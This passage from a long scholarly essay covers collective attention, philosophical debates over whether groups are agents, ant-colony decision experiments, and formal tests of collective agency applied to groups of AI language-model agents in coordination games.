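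Upvotes on Moltbook were also extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws (2026)* measured inequality in the site's opening days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities (2026)* cites a study in which a tenth of the posts received nearly 97% of the upvotes, a far more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

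These comparisons need some caution. People write the agents' instructions, and a security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts then registered. De Marzo and colleagues had to discard posts that spammers had flooded, which contained about half of all stored comments. The similarities don't show that people and AI agents pay attention in the same way, because Moltbook copies Reddit's design and its agents learned from human writing.

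A second study shows the mechanism more clearly. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) examined about 1,200 agents that left notes for one another on a small public website, where the only guide to the pages was a list of recent edits. When a page made up a fifth of the latest 100 entries, agents chose it about a fifth of the time.

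The researchers could separate the effects of visibility and popularity, which was hard to do on Digg, by comparing pages that were similar in one but differed in the other. Among pages with similar numbers of previous visitors, a page with ten entries in the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one. The number of previous visitors made little difference among pages with similar numbers of entries, once a page had a few visitors. Attention still became concentrated, because each new note put its page back at the top of the list. In a simulation where agents picked recent entries at random or started new pages, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% in reality.

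### Control or reaction

All these models need only individuals who copy what they see, lose interest or run out of room on their screens, and nobody in them steers the population. *Timescale-agnostic characterisation for collective attention events* (Cann, Weaver and Williams, 2024) likewise reproduced four typical patterns of hashtag use by simulating users with a small set of parameters.

People may sometimes pay attention to the same thing while hardly reacting to one another. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter* (2011), Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues tracked hashtags and found that spread from user to user played a minor role in their popularity, which came mostly from outside causes. After an earthquake, for example, a million people can turn to the same news because each is responding to the earthquake itself.

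A population might still control its attention if its shared interests determined what it noticed, as Jennings proposes. If so, rerunning events with the same interests should produce much the same result. In Gleeson and colleagues' model, different items would become popular each time. Real populations probably fall somewhere in between, although nobody can rerun events on Twitter to check.

The revival of earlier victims' names after George Floyd's death looks more like deliberate redirection. Only part of the population campaigned for it, but a committee also depends on some member to propose a new agenda. The rest of the committee can then accept or reject the proposal for the whole group, whereas a platform's users can only respond individually. If users could vote on how the feed ranked posts, they would have a way to notice that unequal pay kept losing attention and to change that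 together.

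## Whether a group is an agent over and above its members

A committee can vote to change its agenda, which gives it a control over its discussions that a platform's users lack. Philosophers disagree about whether the committee is itself an agent or "the committee" is just a convenient name for its members. Realists about group agency think some groups are agents in their own right, with attitudes that one can't simply infer from their members' attitudes. Eliminativists think only individuals are agents. Many of them are also fictionalists, who find it useful to talk as if groups were agents too.

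### The argument for realism

List and Pettit's argument for realism has five steps.

1. A group that pursues goals over time must keep its judgments on linked questions consistent, or it will work against itself.
2. Because of the discursive dilemma, it can't be sure of doing this if it follows the majority on every question.
3. It must therefore be ready to hold judgments that most of its members, or even all of them, reject.
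4. The best way to explain and predict what such a group does is to start from the group's own judgments and goals.
5. If we need to treat something as an agent to explain its behaviour, then it is an agent.

The first three steps go back at least to Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Pettit argues that any group with avowed purposes will face the dilemma and has to impose "the discipline of reason" on itself as a group.

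The last step draws on interpretationism, developed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It is far easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by studying the physics of its circuits. Dennett calls making this kind of assumption taking the intentional stance. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is an agent, whatever it is made of. Deborah Tollefsen and other philosophers have applied the idea to organizations.

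The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Suppose the three judges in the contract case vote on the premises and so hold the defendant liable, although only one of them thinks he is. A lawyer preparing another case about the same contract should assume that the court takes it to be valid. A lawyer who asked the judges only about liability would be wrong about what the court had decided. But a lawyer who knew each judge's opinion on every point, and how the court votes, could have predicted the verdict. So realists have to explain what the court's own attitudes add.

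### Why realism doesn't need a group spirit

List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, and that the group's mind is not an extra force. The group's attitudes can't differ unless there is some difference in what its members think or do. This is compatible with the third step, as the example of two courts that both vote on the premises can show.

| | First court | Second court |
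|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Did the defendant break it? | yes, no, yes | yes, no, no |
| Each judge's own view on liability | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Court's verdict | liable | not liable |

The judges' opinions on liability are the same in both courts, but the verdicts differ, so the verdict doesn't supervene on those opinions alone. It does supervene on everything the judges contribute, including their votes on the other questions and their acceptance of the procedure, because the verdict can't change unless some of that changes.

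Supervenience shows that realism is coherent, but it isn't evidence that realism is true. A committee's average height also supervenes on facts about its members, and nobody thinks this makes the committee an agent.

### Members who vote strategically

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that a group may have to adopt judgments that its members don't share, but he denies that we need the group's own mind to explain them. Because members can vote strategically, he thinks we should explain the group's judgments by the members' own beliefs and preferences.

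In the first court, the second judge could save the defendant by voting against the contract, much as one member could block the candidate in the tenure vote. If he votes honestly, Moen would infer that he cared more about getting the court to recognize the contract than about the verdict. The third judge faces the same choice about the breach. Moen's analysis leads to the following conclusions about this court.

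| | Second and third judges care most about the premises | They care most about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Court votes on the premises | liable | not liable |
| Court votes only on liability | liable | not liable |

The judges' priorities determine the verdict, whichever procedure the court uses. In the bottom left cell, the two judges vote for liability because that verdict implies that the court accepts the premise they care about. If this is typical, it is a mistake to treat the procedure as the group's way of making up its mind.

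Moen infers the judges' priorities from their votes, but a judge who votes honestly might do so from duty or habit, or because she has no idea how her colleagues will vote. If we always find a preference to fit the vote, the explanation can't fail, but it doesn't predict anything. Moen would need independent evidence of what the members care about. Such evidence is often available in a small committee, where people know what each member badly wants.

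Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* gives a more striking case. A political party votes on three statements: that greenhouse gases cause global warming, that the party should support cuts in emissions if they do, and that it should support cuts. Two thirds of the members oppose cuts, and they vote against both the first and second statements to make sure of winning. The party ends up denying that greenhouse gases cause warming, even though every member knows that they do.

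Someone who took the intentional stance towards the party would expect it to accept the obvious evidence. According to Moen, its denial makes sense only when we look at the members, so the party is not functioning as an agent. The lie is only a precaution, since a majority already rejects the second statement, but people do take precautions when they aren't sure how others will vote.

Still, Moen goes too far when he says there is no pattern at the level of the party. "It denies global warming because it doesn't want to cut emissions" is a good explanation of the party's position, and it helps to predict what will be in the manifesto. We explain individuals in the same way. Moen imagines a woman called Linda who rejects the evidence because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He says Linda differs from the party because she doesn't contain smaller agents with strategies of their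 own. That difference affects how the false belief arose, but it doesn't stop the belief from guiding what the party does next.

Another of Moen's cases seems to favour realism. Suppose a company lets its sales office decide whether demand will grow and its engineers decide whether growing demand would justify a new factory. The sales staff all expect growth but don't think it would justify a factory. The engineers all think it would, but don't expect growth. Each office answers yes to its own question, so the company builds a factory that every one of these employees opposes. Moen says we have to look at the individuals to make sense of this. But anyone who knew the company's two official judgments could have predicted the factory, while anyone who relied on a poll about whether to build it would have predicted the opposite. Moen calls the case very special, and relies more on cases of strategic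 voting because they are common.

List and Pettit agree that a group needs to give its members reasons to be honest. They suggest changing what members care about, for instance by making honesty a source of esteem, but admit that this is hard. Moen concludes that their theory works only for idealized people. It seems fairer to say that the theory works for some groups and not others, depending on how often strategic voting makes a group's judgments a poor guide to its behaviour.

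### Useful fictions

Moen has no objection to people talking about what companies and states want. He takes from Pettit three ways such talk can be useful without being literally true. It can be shorthand for a long story about individuals. It can give weight to the words of a spokesperson, as Thomas Hobbes thought it did for the state. And it can simplify a theory, as when scholars of international relations model one country's wish to cut its defence budget as depending on its beliefs about a rival's.

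Moen thinks group agency is never more than this, because we shouldn't attribute more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need in order to understand it. List and Pettit accept this principle of parsimony, but compare explaining a group by its members to explaining a person by her neurons. Moen answers that neurons, unlike a group's members, don't supply a rival explanation in terms of beliefs and desires.

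In a brief footnote replying to Moen, Pettit writes that members "remain ultimately in charge" and that a group's autonomy doesn't take away their power. This is a good answer to the claim that a group can't be an agent if individuals control it, since a group can exercise control through its members. But Pettit doesn't address parsimony in the footnote. We might not need to attribute attitudes to the group if its members' attitudes explain everything.

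Pettit's better answer is that a group's procedures can outlast its personnel. Suppose a bank refuses loans above four times an applicant's salary, and over ten years replaces everyone who approves loans. One employee follows the rule because she believes in it, another because he fears his boss, so an explanation based on individuals has to start again with each new employee. The bank's policy predicts the refusals without these details, and would have done so even if the bank had hired different people.

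This reply works for organizations with lasting procedures but is much weaker for three judges who know one another well or a party that two members can steer. Moen could say, correctly, that each employee's obedience still has an individual explanation, but only someone who knew a great deal about every employee could explain it without mentioning the group's policy. Moen grants that higher-level and lower-level explanations can complement each other, and that some groups behave predictably enough to make commitments. The remaining dispute is whether an agent can be real if a more detailed account could leave it out. Denying that it can seems too strict, because many useful things would fail the same test.

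Pettit also accepts that the fictionalist is partly right about groups that follow a single spokesperson. One might describe such a group as just the spokesperson, made more powerful by other people's obedience. He thinks the case is different when majority votes conflict and the members have to construct the group's position themselves.

### Synchronized individuals

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues that a scientific account of group behaviour does not need group agents. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how human cooperation evolved.

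According to Tomasello, when chimpanzees hunt monkeys together, each is trying to catch the monkey for itself, as their scramble for the meat suggests. Early humans became able to share a goal, such as hunting a particular antelope, in which each partner had a role and knew the other's. Much later, as groups grew, people learned to cooperate with strangers through norms that everyone in their culture knew. Spiegel emphasizes that at both stages there are only individuals, who synchronize their intentions. They must at least all want, explicitly or not, to belong to the group, and other norms arise by combining their separate intentions.

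This describes Pettit's rescuers on the beach well, but he doesn't count them as a group agent either. He also doubts that the members of a group agent must want to belong. A worker may take a job only because the alternative is starvation. For Pettit, such a worker must know that she is contributing to what the company does, but she need not contribute willingly.

Spiegel makes three objections to List and Pettit. The first is that describing a group as one agent is simpler, but simplicity is only a practical advantage. She compares it to thermodynamics, which describes a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does, although one can derive its laws from the behaviour of the particles. The comparison is apt but may not help her, because physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that nothing has a temperature. A complete account of a company in terms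 of its employees might likewise explain what the company's agency consists of without showing that it has none.

Her second objection is that supervenience only relabels the problem with majority voting. When majority votes contradict each other, we could say that the people failed to form a group view, or we could relax the conditions on how they combine their judgments. She is right that a contradiction among votes doesn't by itself create a mind. But List and Pettit's solutions do relax those conditions, for example by letting the group deduce its conclusion from its premises. The argument for a group agent depends on people then acting on that conclusion and using it to settle later questions.

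The third objection concerns responsibility. In 2019, Facebook faced a US penalty of about five billion dollars for violating its users' privacy. List and Pettit think that holding a company responsible gives its members a reason to keep their leaders in check. Spiegel argues that only individuals bear such a penalty, and they may include employees who lose their jobs and investors who knew nothing about the violations. This is a serious worry about fines, and it shows that the usefulness of blaming companies can't prove that they are agents, but the unfairness of a fine doesn't rule out their being agents.

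### Dealing with groups as persons

Pettit also thinks we recognize group agents mainly by dealing with them, rather than by watching them cope with their surroundings. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* argues that both kinds of evidence can help show that a human being is an agent, but that in practice only a group's dealings with others can show that it is one. Groups that qualify as agents can make contracts and commitments, and according to the chapter this makes them more than "fronts for individual agents".

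Pettit (2023) explains how a group can commit itself. Suppose a manager tells a supplier that she personally expects to want 10,000 parts next year. If she doesn't order them, she can say that she misjudged her own mind or that she changed it. When a company's authorized representative announces that the company intends to buy the parts, the company can't later say it misjudged its intention, because the announcement made that its intention. If it promises to buy them, it also gives up the excuse that it changed its mind, and its need for a good reputation gives it a reason to keep its word.

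That plausibly explains why organizations can be reliable partners. It is less clear that it refutes fictionalism, since Moen agrees that groups can make commitments. A company with one owner and no staff can also sign a contract, and it may well be a front for its owner. A promise is better evidence of a group agent if the company keeps it when everyone who made it has left and few of the current staff would have made it.

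### Decision procedures and effort

Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a group is an agent if it has its own procedure for reaching decisions, one that takes in and processes reasons differently from the way its members do individually. The members must be committed, at least tacitly, to abiding by its decisions, and the procedure must depend on what they contribute.

A group can meet these conditions even if its decisions always match the majority's opinion. This is an advantage over arguments that start from the discursive dilemma, because it would be odd if a hiring committee became an agent only when its members' votes conflicted. Strategic voting is also less of a problem for Collins, since a procedure can process dishonest votes. But this makes her standard easier to meet. A committee whose members constantly manipulate its decision procedure might count as an agent, although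 its stated reasons would be a poor guide to what it does next.

Rovane (2019) rejects the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that each human being is automatically one agent. She thinks an agent exists where thoughts and actions form a rational unity, which takes effort and will to achieve. People can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several. On her view, a group agent is an individual agent spread over more than one human being.

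Rovane argues that people who put their effort into a group's unity typically lose some of their own unity. Suppose a lecturer helps decide which courses her department should drop. If she reasons from the department's point of view, her fear of losing her favourite course doesn't count, though it may matter a great deal to her at home. Her thinking now serves two points of view, neither of which includes everything in her head. Rovane contrasts this with Rousseau's ideal of a political community that leaves its citizens intact as separate agents. She thinks Rousseau's ideal is a bad model for corporations, armies or orchestras, whose aims aren't simply those of their members.

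Rovane's view explains why strategic voting matters. The members of Moen's party reasoned from their own points of view and used the vote as a tool, so they hadn't made the effort that would unify the party. But it seems an exaggeration to say the lecturer has split. She can ask whether to stay in a department that wants to drop her course, and to answer, she has to consider the department's reasons and her own together.

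The AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo also study agency at different scales. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit points out that game theory describes how agents deal with one another, but mostly not how an agent relates to the agents it consists of. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Ngo suggests understanding a single mind as a coalition of smaller agents. If he is right, Moen's contrast between the party and Linda becomes a matter of degree. But neither researcher has worked out a full theory yet, and the idea that Linda contains agents with their own strategies is as controversial as the idea that the party is an agent.

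### Priorities without deliberation in ant colonies

All these accounts are mainly about people who know they belong to a group. Pettit notes that an ant colony also pursues goals like a single animal, even as its nest sites, food sources and enemies change, although its members act more or less mechanically. A colony can't sign a contract, so contracts can't be the only evidence that a group is an agent. Experiments can provide other evidence by comparing what a colony does with what its members do alone.

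The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt studied *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities such as rock crevices. A colony usually has a few hundred workers at most. When it needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites. They lead other ants to a good site sooner than to a poor one, so ants gather faster at better sites. Once a site holds enough ants, they begin carrying the rest of the colony there, so the colony can choose a home without any ant surveying all the sites or counting votes.

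These ants prefer nests with dark interiors and narrow entrances. In *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011), Sasaki and Pratt made them choose between a darker nest and one with a narrower entrance. They also offered a decoy that was clearly worse than one of these nests but not clearly worse than the other. For example, a decoy might be as dark as the dark nest but have an even wider entrance. Such a decoy gives an ant no reason to change its preference between the original two nests, but similar decoys often change people's choices between products.

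The decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not those of colonies. This is nearly the reverse of the discursive dilemma, in which consistent members form an inconsistent group. A likely explanation is that a lone ant has to visit and compare several nests. In a colony, most ants visit only one or a few, so a decoy has less chance to distort their judgment.

A second experiment supports this explanation. In *Groups Have a Larger Cognitive Capacity Than Individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt offered ants either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Single ants chose worse with eight nests than with two, while colonies coped much better with eight. Each ant in a colony inspected only a small share of the nests, but together the ants inspected them all.

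Sasaki and Pratt then tested whether a colony's priorities can change, in *Ants Learn to Rely on More Informative Attributes during Decision-Making* (2013). They had colonies choose between nests that differed in only one of two features, such as the width of the entrance. Afterwards, the colonies gave that feature more weight relative to the other. This is sensible, because a feature that is the same in every nest can't help a colony choose between them.

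A colony can therefore have priorities, in the sense of weights on competing concerns, and can revise them from experience, without any meeting or rule for combining its members' rankings. In the decoy experiment, the colony's preference was also more stable than those of its members when they were tested alone, which is some reason to attribute the preference to the colony. The learning experiment is weaker evidence that a priority belongs to the colony. Perhaps each ant learned to pay more attention to entrances, so that the colony's new priority was just the sum of its members' new priorities. Or perhaps the ants' standards stayed much the same, but different ants took the lead in recruiting. Measuring only the colony's choices can't distinguish these possibilities.

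Colonies aren't always better at choosing than single ants, either. In another 2013 study, Sasaki, Pratt and their colleagues varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies were more likely than single ants to pick the better nest when the difference was small, but less likely when it was large. In the researchers' model, both results come from recruitment. As ants lead others to a site, small differences in quality grow into large differences in the number of ants at each site, but a few early recruits to the worse site can also commit the whole colony to it.

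## Tests that measure whether a set of agents acts as one

The ant experiments couldn't show whether a colony's new priority was more than the sum of its members' priorities. Two recent tests approach this kind of problem with more general mathematics. One checks whether a model with a single goal-directed agent predicts what a group will do when circumstances change. The other measures how far a group's future depends on its members jointly rather than one by one.

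### A simpler model of the same group

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, which many realists about group agency rely on. But Jørgensen and colleagues define successful prediction precisely, and their definition also covers predictions of what the group would do if someone changed its circumstances.

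Their main example is the actor-critic program, a common design for software that learns from rewards. Suppose such a program controls a robot similar to Pettit's and has to grip a fallen bottle by the neck or by the base. The bottle ends up either upright or on its side. At first, an upright bottle earns a reward 90% of the time and a fallen one 10% of the time. Then someone swaps these two percentages.

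| | Grip by the neck | Grip by the base |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bottle ends upright | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of a reward at first | 26% | 66% |
| Chance of a reward after the swap | 74% | 34% |

The program has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic's goal is to accurately predict the reward for each grip. The actor chooses a grip, and its goal is to get a high prediction from the critic. Together they grip the base at first and the neck after the swap, as a single agent that wanted the reward would, even though neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

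Earlier researchers had suggested viewing the program as one agent but hadn't justified it. The puzzle was that the program as a whole seems to have a reason to influence the bottle, although a standard analysis of each part's incentives shows none. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model makes the same choice as the two parts for any probabilities in the table, as long as the critic predicts correctly and the actor follows those predictions.

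Their proof uses causal abstraction. A causal model consists of variables and rules for how they affect one another, so it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. There are two ways to predict the result of an intervention such as the swap. We can make the change in the detailed model, see what happens, and translate the outcome into the simple model's terms. Or we can translate the change first and see what happens in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always give the same answer:

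P(τ(V); y) = P(V*; ω(y)).

Here V and V* are the variables of the detailed and simple models, and y is an intervention in the detailed model. The function τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions. The two sides must match for every intervention that ω covers, including doing nothing. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention in the simple model must also correspond to some intervention in the detailed one.

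Whether a group passes the test depends on which interventions the test includes. If a hacker made the robot's critic always prefer the neck, the robot would grip the neck whatever the reward. The single-agent model couldn't represent what had gone wrong, because it has no critic in it.

The actor and the critic act as one agent although their goals differ, but even agents with exactly the same goal may fail to act as one. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't phone each other. Meeting at a good café is worth 2 to both, meeting at a dull one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If each does what is best given where the other is going, they could both end up at the dull café, because neither gains by going to the good one alone. A single agent that decided for both would always choose the good café. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that the result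 depends on how the players reason. The two players would count as one agent if each chose assuming that the other would respond in the best way.

### Ruling out trivial agents

Almost anything can seem rational if its supposed goal is empty enough. A rock, for example, does as well as possible at a goal that values every outcome equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it would follow different rules in at least two situations.

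A system passes only if it would change the rule it follows, and not just its behaviour, when the rule gives bad results. A sunflower moves with the sun, but it would presumably go on following the same rule if sunlight started to harm it. Pettit's bottle robot also fails if its program is fixed, because it would keep levering up bottles even if that broke them. Pettit counts the robot as an agent, so this standard is stricter than his in one respect. A robot that changed its program when it got bad results could pass.

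Even with this requirement, something that changed its rule arbitrarily whenever the weather changed would count as a non-trivial agent relative to a goal that values every outcome equally. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher specifies a goal that makes some behaviour irrational.

One of the paper's propositions shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member follows a fixed rule, whatever happens elsewhere in the system, and the simple model is a strong abstraction and keeps all the information that the members respond to. Under these conditions, any change in the group's circumstances corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules after that change, so the group still responds to the same information in the same way and isn't a non-trivial agent.

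The condition about information is necessary. A building's thermostats might all turn on the heating below 15 degrees, while a simple model records only whether the temperature is below 20. When the model records "below 20", the heating will be on most of the time in a hard winter and usually off in a mild one. The building would therefore seem to change its rule with the weather, even though the thermostats' rule stayed the same.

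The proposition could reassure someone who builds a system out of simple scripts. It is harder to apply to language models, whose internal settings usually stay fixed while they work. The proposition may apply if everything a model reads counts as information that its fixed rule responds to, but not if new instructions count as a new rule. Whether it applies to a team of AI agents may therefore depend on how the researcher classifies new instructions.

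### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but total pollution harms them. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers then intervened by lowering a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

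In the detailed model, the voting continues until no citizen can do better by voting differently. The simple model contains only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form:

A × q − B × q² − D × Q².

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a change in each country's ratio of A to B. They tested it on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels.

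| Voting rule | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes honesty their best strategy. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. The sum of formulas of the form above has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The remaining error of 0.062 arises only because the network didn't learn the translation perfectly.

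Median voting is a better test because the result isn't guaranteed by the setup. The country follows its median voter, and an intervention may change who that is. The low error suggests that such changes didn't matter much.

Under a random dictator, the simple model did worse than the baseline, but this doesn't show that these countries aren't agents. Once chance has picked a dictator, the country acts exactly on that citizen's utility, which has the right form. The network knew how citizens' preferences had changed but not who the dictators were, so no amount of training could have made it accurate. Which citizen was picked also mattered a great deal, since one citizen's favourite level can be more than three times another's if we ignore the harm from total pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues say only that the result shows how difficult it is to learn a translation for this rule.

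Whether such a country is an agent depends on how long the dictator stays. If one citizen rules for life, the country has a steady goal, and a network given the ruler's preferences could predict what the country would do. If the country picks a new dictator for every decision, no goal lasts from one decision to the next, so it would be wrong to model the country as an agent with a stable goal, however much information the network had.

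There is a more general problem with the two successes. In the simple model, a country's pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

Suppose D/B is 0.3. If a country pollutes 2 when the total is 10, then A/B must be 10. Now suppose the country perversely raises its pollution to 3 because its citizens want less of it, and the total rises to 11. The simple model can fit this too, with an A/B of 12.6, as if the country had come to like pollution more. If a voting rule always gives the same result for the same preferences, some translation will fit it perfectly, however foolish the rule is. Of the three rules, only the random dictator can give different results for the same preferences.

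Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they used language models with random settings, which can't do anything useful. With a flexible enough translation, an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence predicted the effects of their interventions on these models with 100% accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how the system stores information.

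The pollution study does restrict its translation in one way, by assuming that interventions don't change D/B. For the first two voting rules, the researchers estimated D/B from cases where only other countries' citizens had changed. The assumption is a real constraint, because a country with a steady goal should respond to the total along a straight line. A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. Comparing the simple model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also help. Without these tests, the 95.0% and 88.6% show that the countries' behaviour is predictable, but they are weaker evidence that the countries have goals. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept.

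### What synergy is

In the second test, from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but no part carries alone. Suppose two programs each show a 0 or a 1 at random. In the next round, both will show 1 if their numbers differ now and 0 if they match. The pair carries one bit of synergy, because someone who sees both numbers can predict the next round perfectly, while someone who sees only one learns nothing about it.

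In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish synergy from unique information, which only one part has, and redundant information, which several parts each have. Two thermometers in the same room are mostly redundant, so one can break without much loss. Redundancy makes a system robust in this way, whereas synergy can disappear when a single part fails.

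Riedl's practical criterion compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)].

Vₜ is some feature of the whole group at time t, and X₁,ₜ is the first member's state at that time. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing gives about another. A positive S means that the whole predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of its parts can explain. If V is the sum of the two programs' numbers, S is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

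The formula subtracts redundant information once for every member that has it. If the whole carries 0.6 bits about its future and each of ten members carries the same 0.6 bits, S is 0.6 − (10 × 0.6) = −5.4 bits. A group can therefore have some synergy and still get a negative score.

A positive score doesn't prove that the members affect one another, either. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, then repeat their own number in the next round without seeing the other's. Their total in the first round predicts their total in the second perfectly, which gives 1.5 bits of information, while each person's first number alone gives 0.5 bits about the second total. The score is 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 bits, although neither person affects the other.

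Riedl therefore compares each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of the same data. Some of the shuffles change the order of the rounds, which breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any coordination between agents, so a score that beats these shuffles might still come from habits alone. Some of the robustness checks are stricter and subtract what the agents would do if each followed the feedback independently.

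### Ten agents guess a number

In the experiment, ten AI agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The natural strategy of guessing the middle of the remaining range fails if every agent uses it. Suppose the target is 125. If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. They could alternate between the two forever. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, for example five guessing 12 and five guessing 13.

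Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the plain condition, the agents got only the rules and advice to start from the middle of the range. In the second, each agent also had an invented personality, such as that of a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personalities and instructions to consider what the others might guess and complement those guesses. One agent in this condition guessed 8 to cover the low end in case another agent picked 9 or 10.

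With this instruction, more groups had agents with consistent differences, such as always guessing a little higher than the rest. The guesses of any three agents also better predicted how far off the group would be in the next round. Their predictive power was clearly above zero only in the third condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But three agents together predicted little more than the best pair among them, so the greater predictability came mainly from agents changing their guesses together.

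The instruction didn't make the groups significantly more successful. Success was related to a combination of synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted it alone. Riedl suggests that a group needs members who contribute different things and also work toward the same goal. That is plausible, but groups stop playing once they succeed, which makes it hard to tell whether coordination leads to success. The analysis therefore uses only the first ten rounds and adjusts for groups that had already finished.

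The evidence for synergy is mixed. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the practical criterion at the 0.05 level, and about 5% would pass by chance if there were no synergy. But a test that pooled all 600 groups was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Pooling can reveal an effect that is too small to detect in any one group.

Still, this pattern is odd, because a weak but real effect would normally make somewhat more than 5% of the groups reach significance. The p-values for single groups may therefore be unreliable. In a separate analysis, the typical group scored higher than its shuffled data in every condition, though the evidence was weaker in the third (p = 0.02). There may well be a little synergy on average, but a researcher couldn't use this criterion to tell whether a particular group had it.

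Riedl also measured synergy in pairs of agents, by how well two agents' current guesses together predict their next ones. About 32% of the groups passed this test at the 0.05 level. The share was 37% in the plain condition and 44% with personalities, but only 18% when the agents were also told to think about the others. Yet in some stricter checks, including one that used just the first ten rounds, only the third condition passed. The instruction clearly made the groups more predictable, but whether it gave them more synergy depends on the method. As Riedl and Rosas acknowledge, the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcomes and timescales a researcher should use.

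Four other models played the same game, with 100 groups per condition. Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B rarely succeeded. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others were doing, and did better when instructed to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most successful of the four, with between 60% and 75% of its groups reaching the target. Groups can evidently do well at this game without a clear sign of synergy. The pooled test of the practical criterion found none in Gemini's groups (p = 0.66), although the separate analysis of scores found some in two of the three conditions.

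*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with earlier data on human groups of 2 to 17 players in a game where the players' guesses must add up to a target. In some games, the players learned exactly how far off their total was. If it was 20 too high, a human group typically lowered it by about 15 in the next round, while groups of language models lowered it by about 28 and so overshot. In the large human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess for an entire game of this kind, which made the total easier for the others to correct, but no language model did this. Human groups also got faster over successive games, whereas the models improved little or not at all.

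Even models that solved the game about as quickly as people switched their guesses far more often, so similar results can come from quite different kinds of coordination. The human data also point to a limitation of measuring coordination by information. A player who never changes her guess may be very helpful, but her guess carries no information about what the group will do next, because it is the same whatever happens. (The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may play differently.)

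### Goals and integration

We can apply the first test to the game from the second. One person choosing the total, from 0 to 500, could always find the target within nine guesses by halving the range each time. Only about 23% of Riedl's groups finished before the tenth round, so a model that treats the group as one perfectly rational guesser would often be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for weaker standards of rationality, and a model of a less rational guesser might fit. A researcher could test this by changing the target halfway through and seeing whether the group adjusted as that guesser would.

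The two tests can give opposite results. A country with a dictator for life could pass the first because it pursues the dictator's goals under changing circumstances. But it could have no synergy, since the dictator's state alone may predict everything the country does next. The two programs that compare their numbers have a full bit of synergy, but they follow fixed rules and aren't trying to achieve anything. Riedl also warns that synergy can arise in very simple systems and isn't a sign of sophisticated thought.

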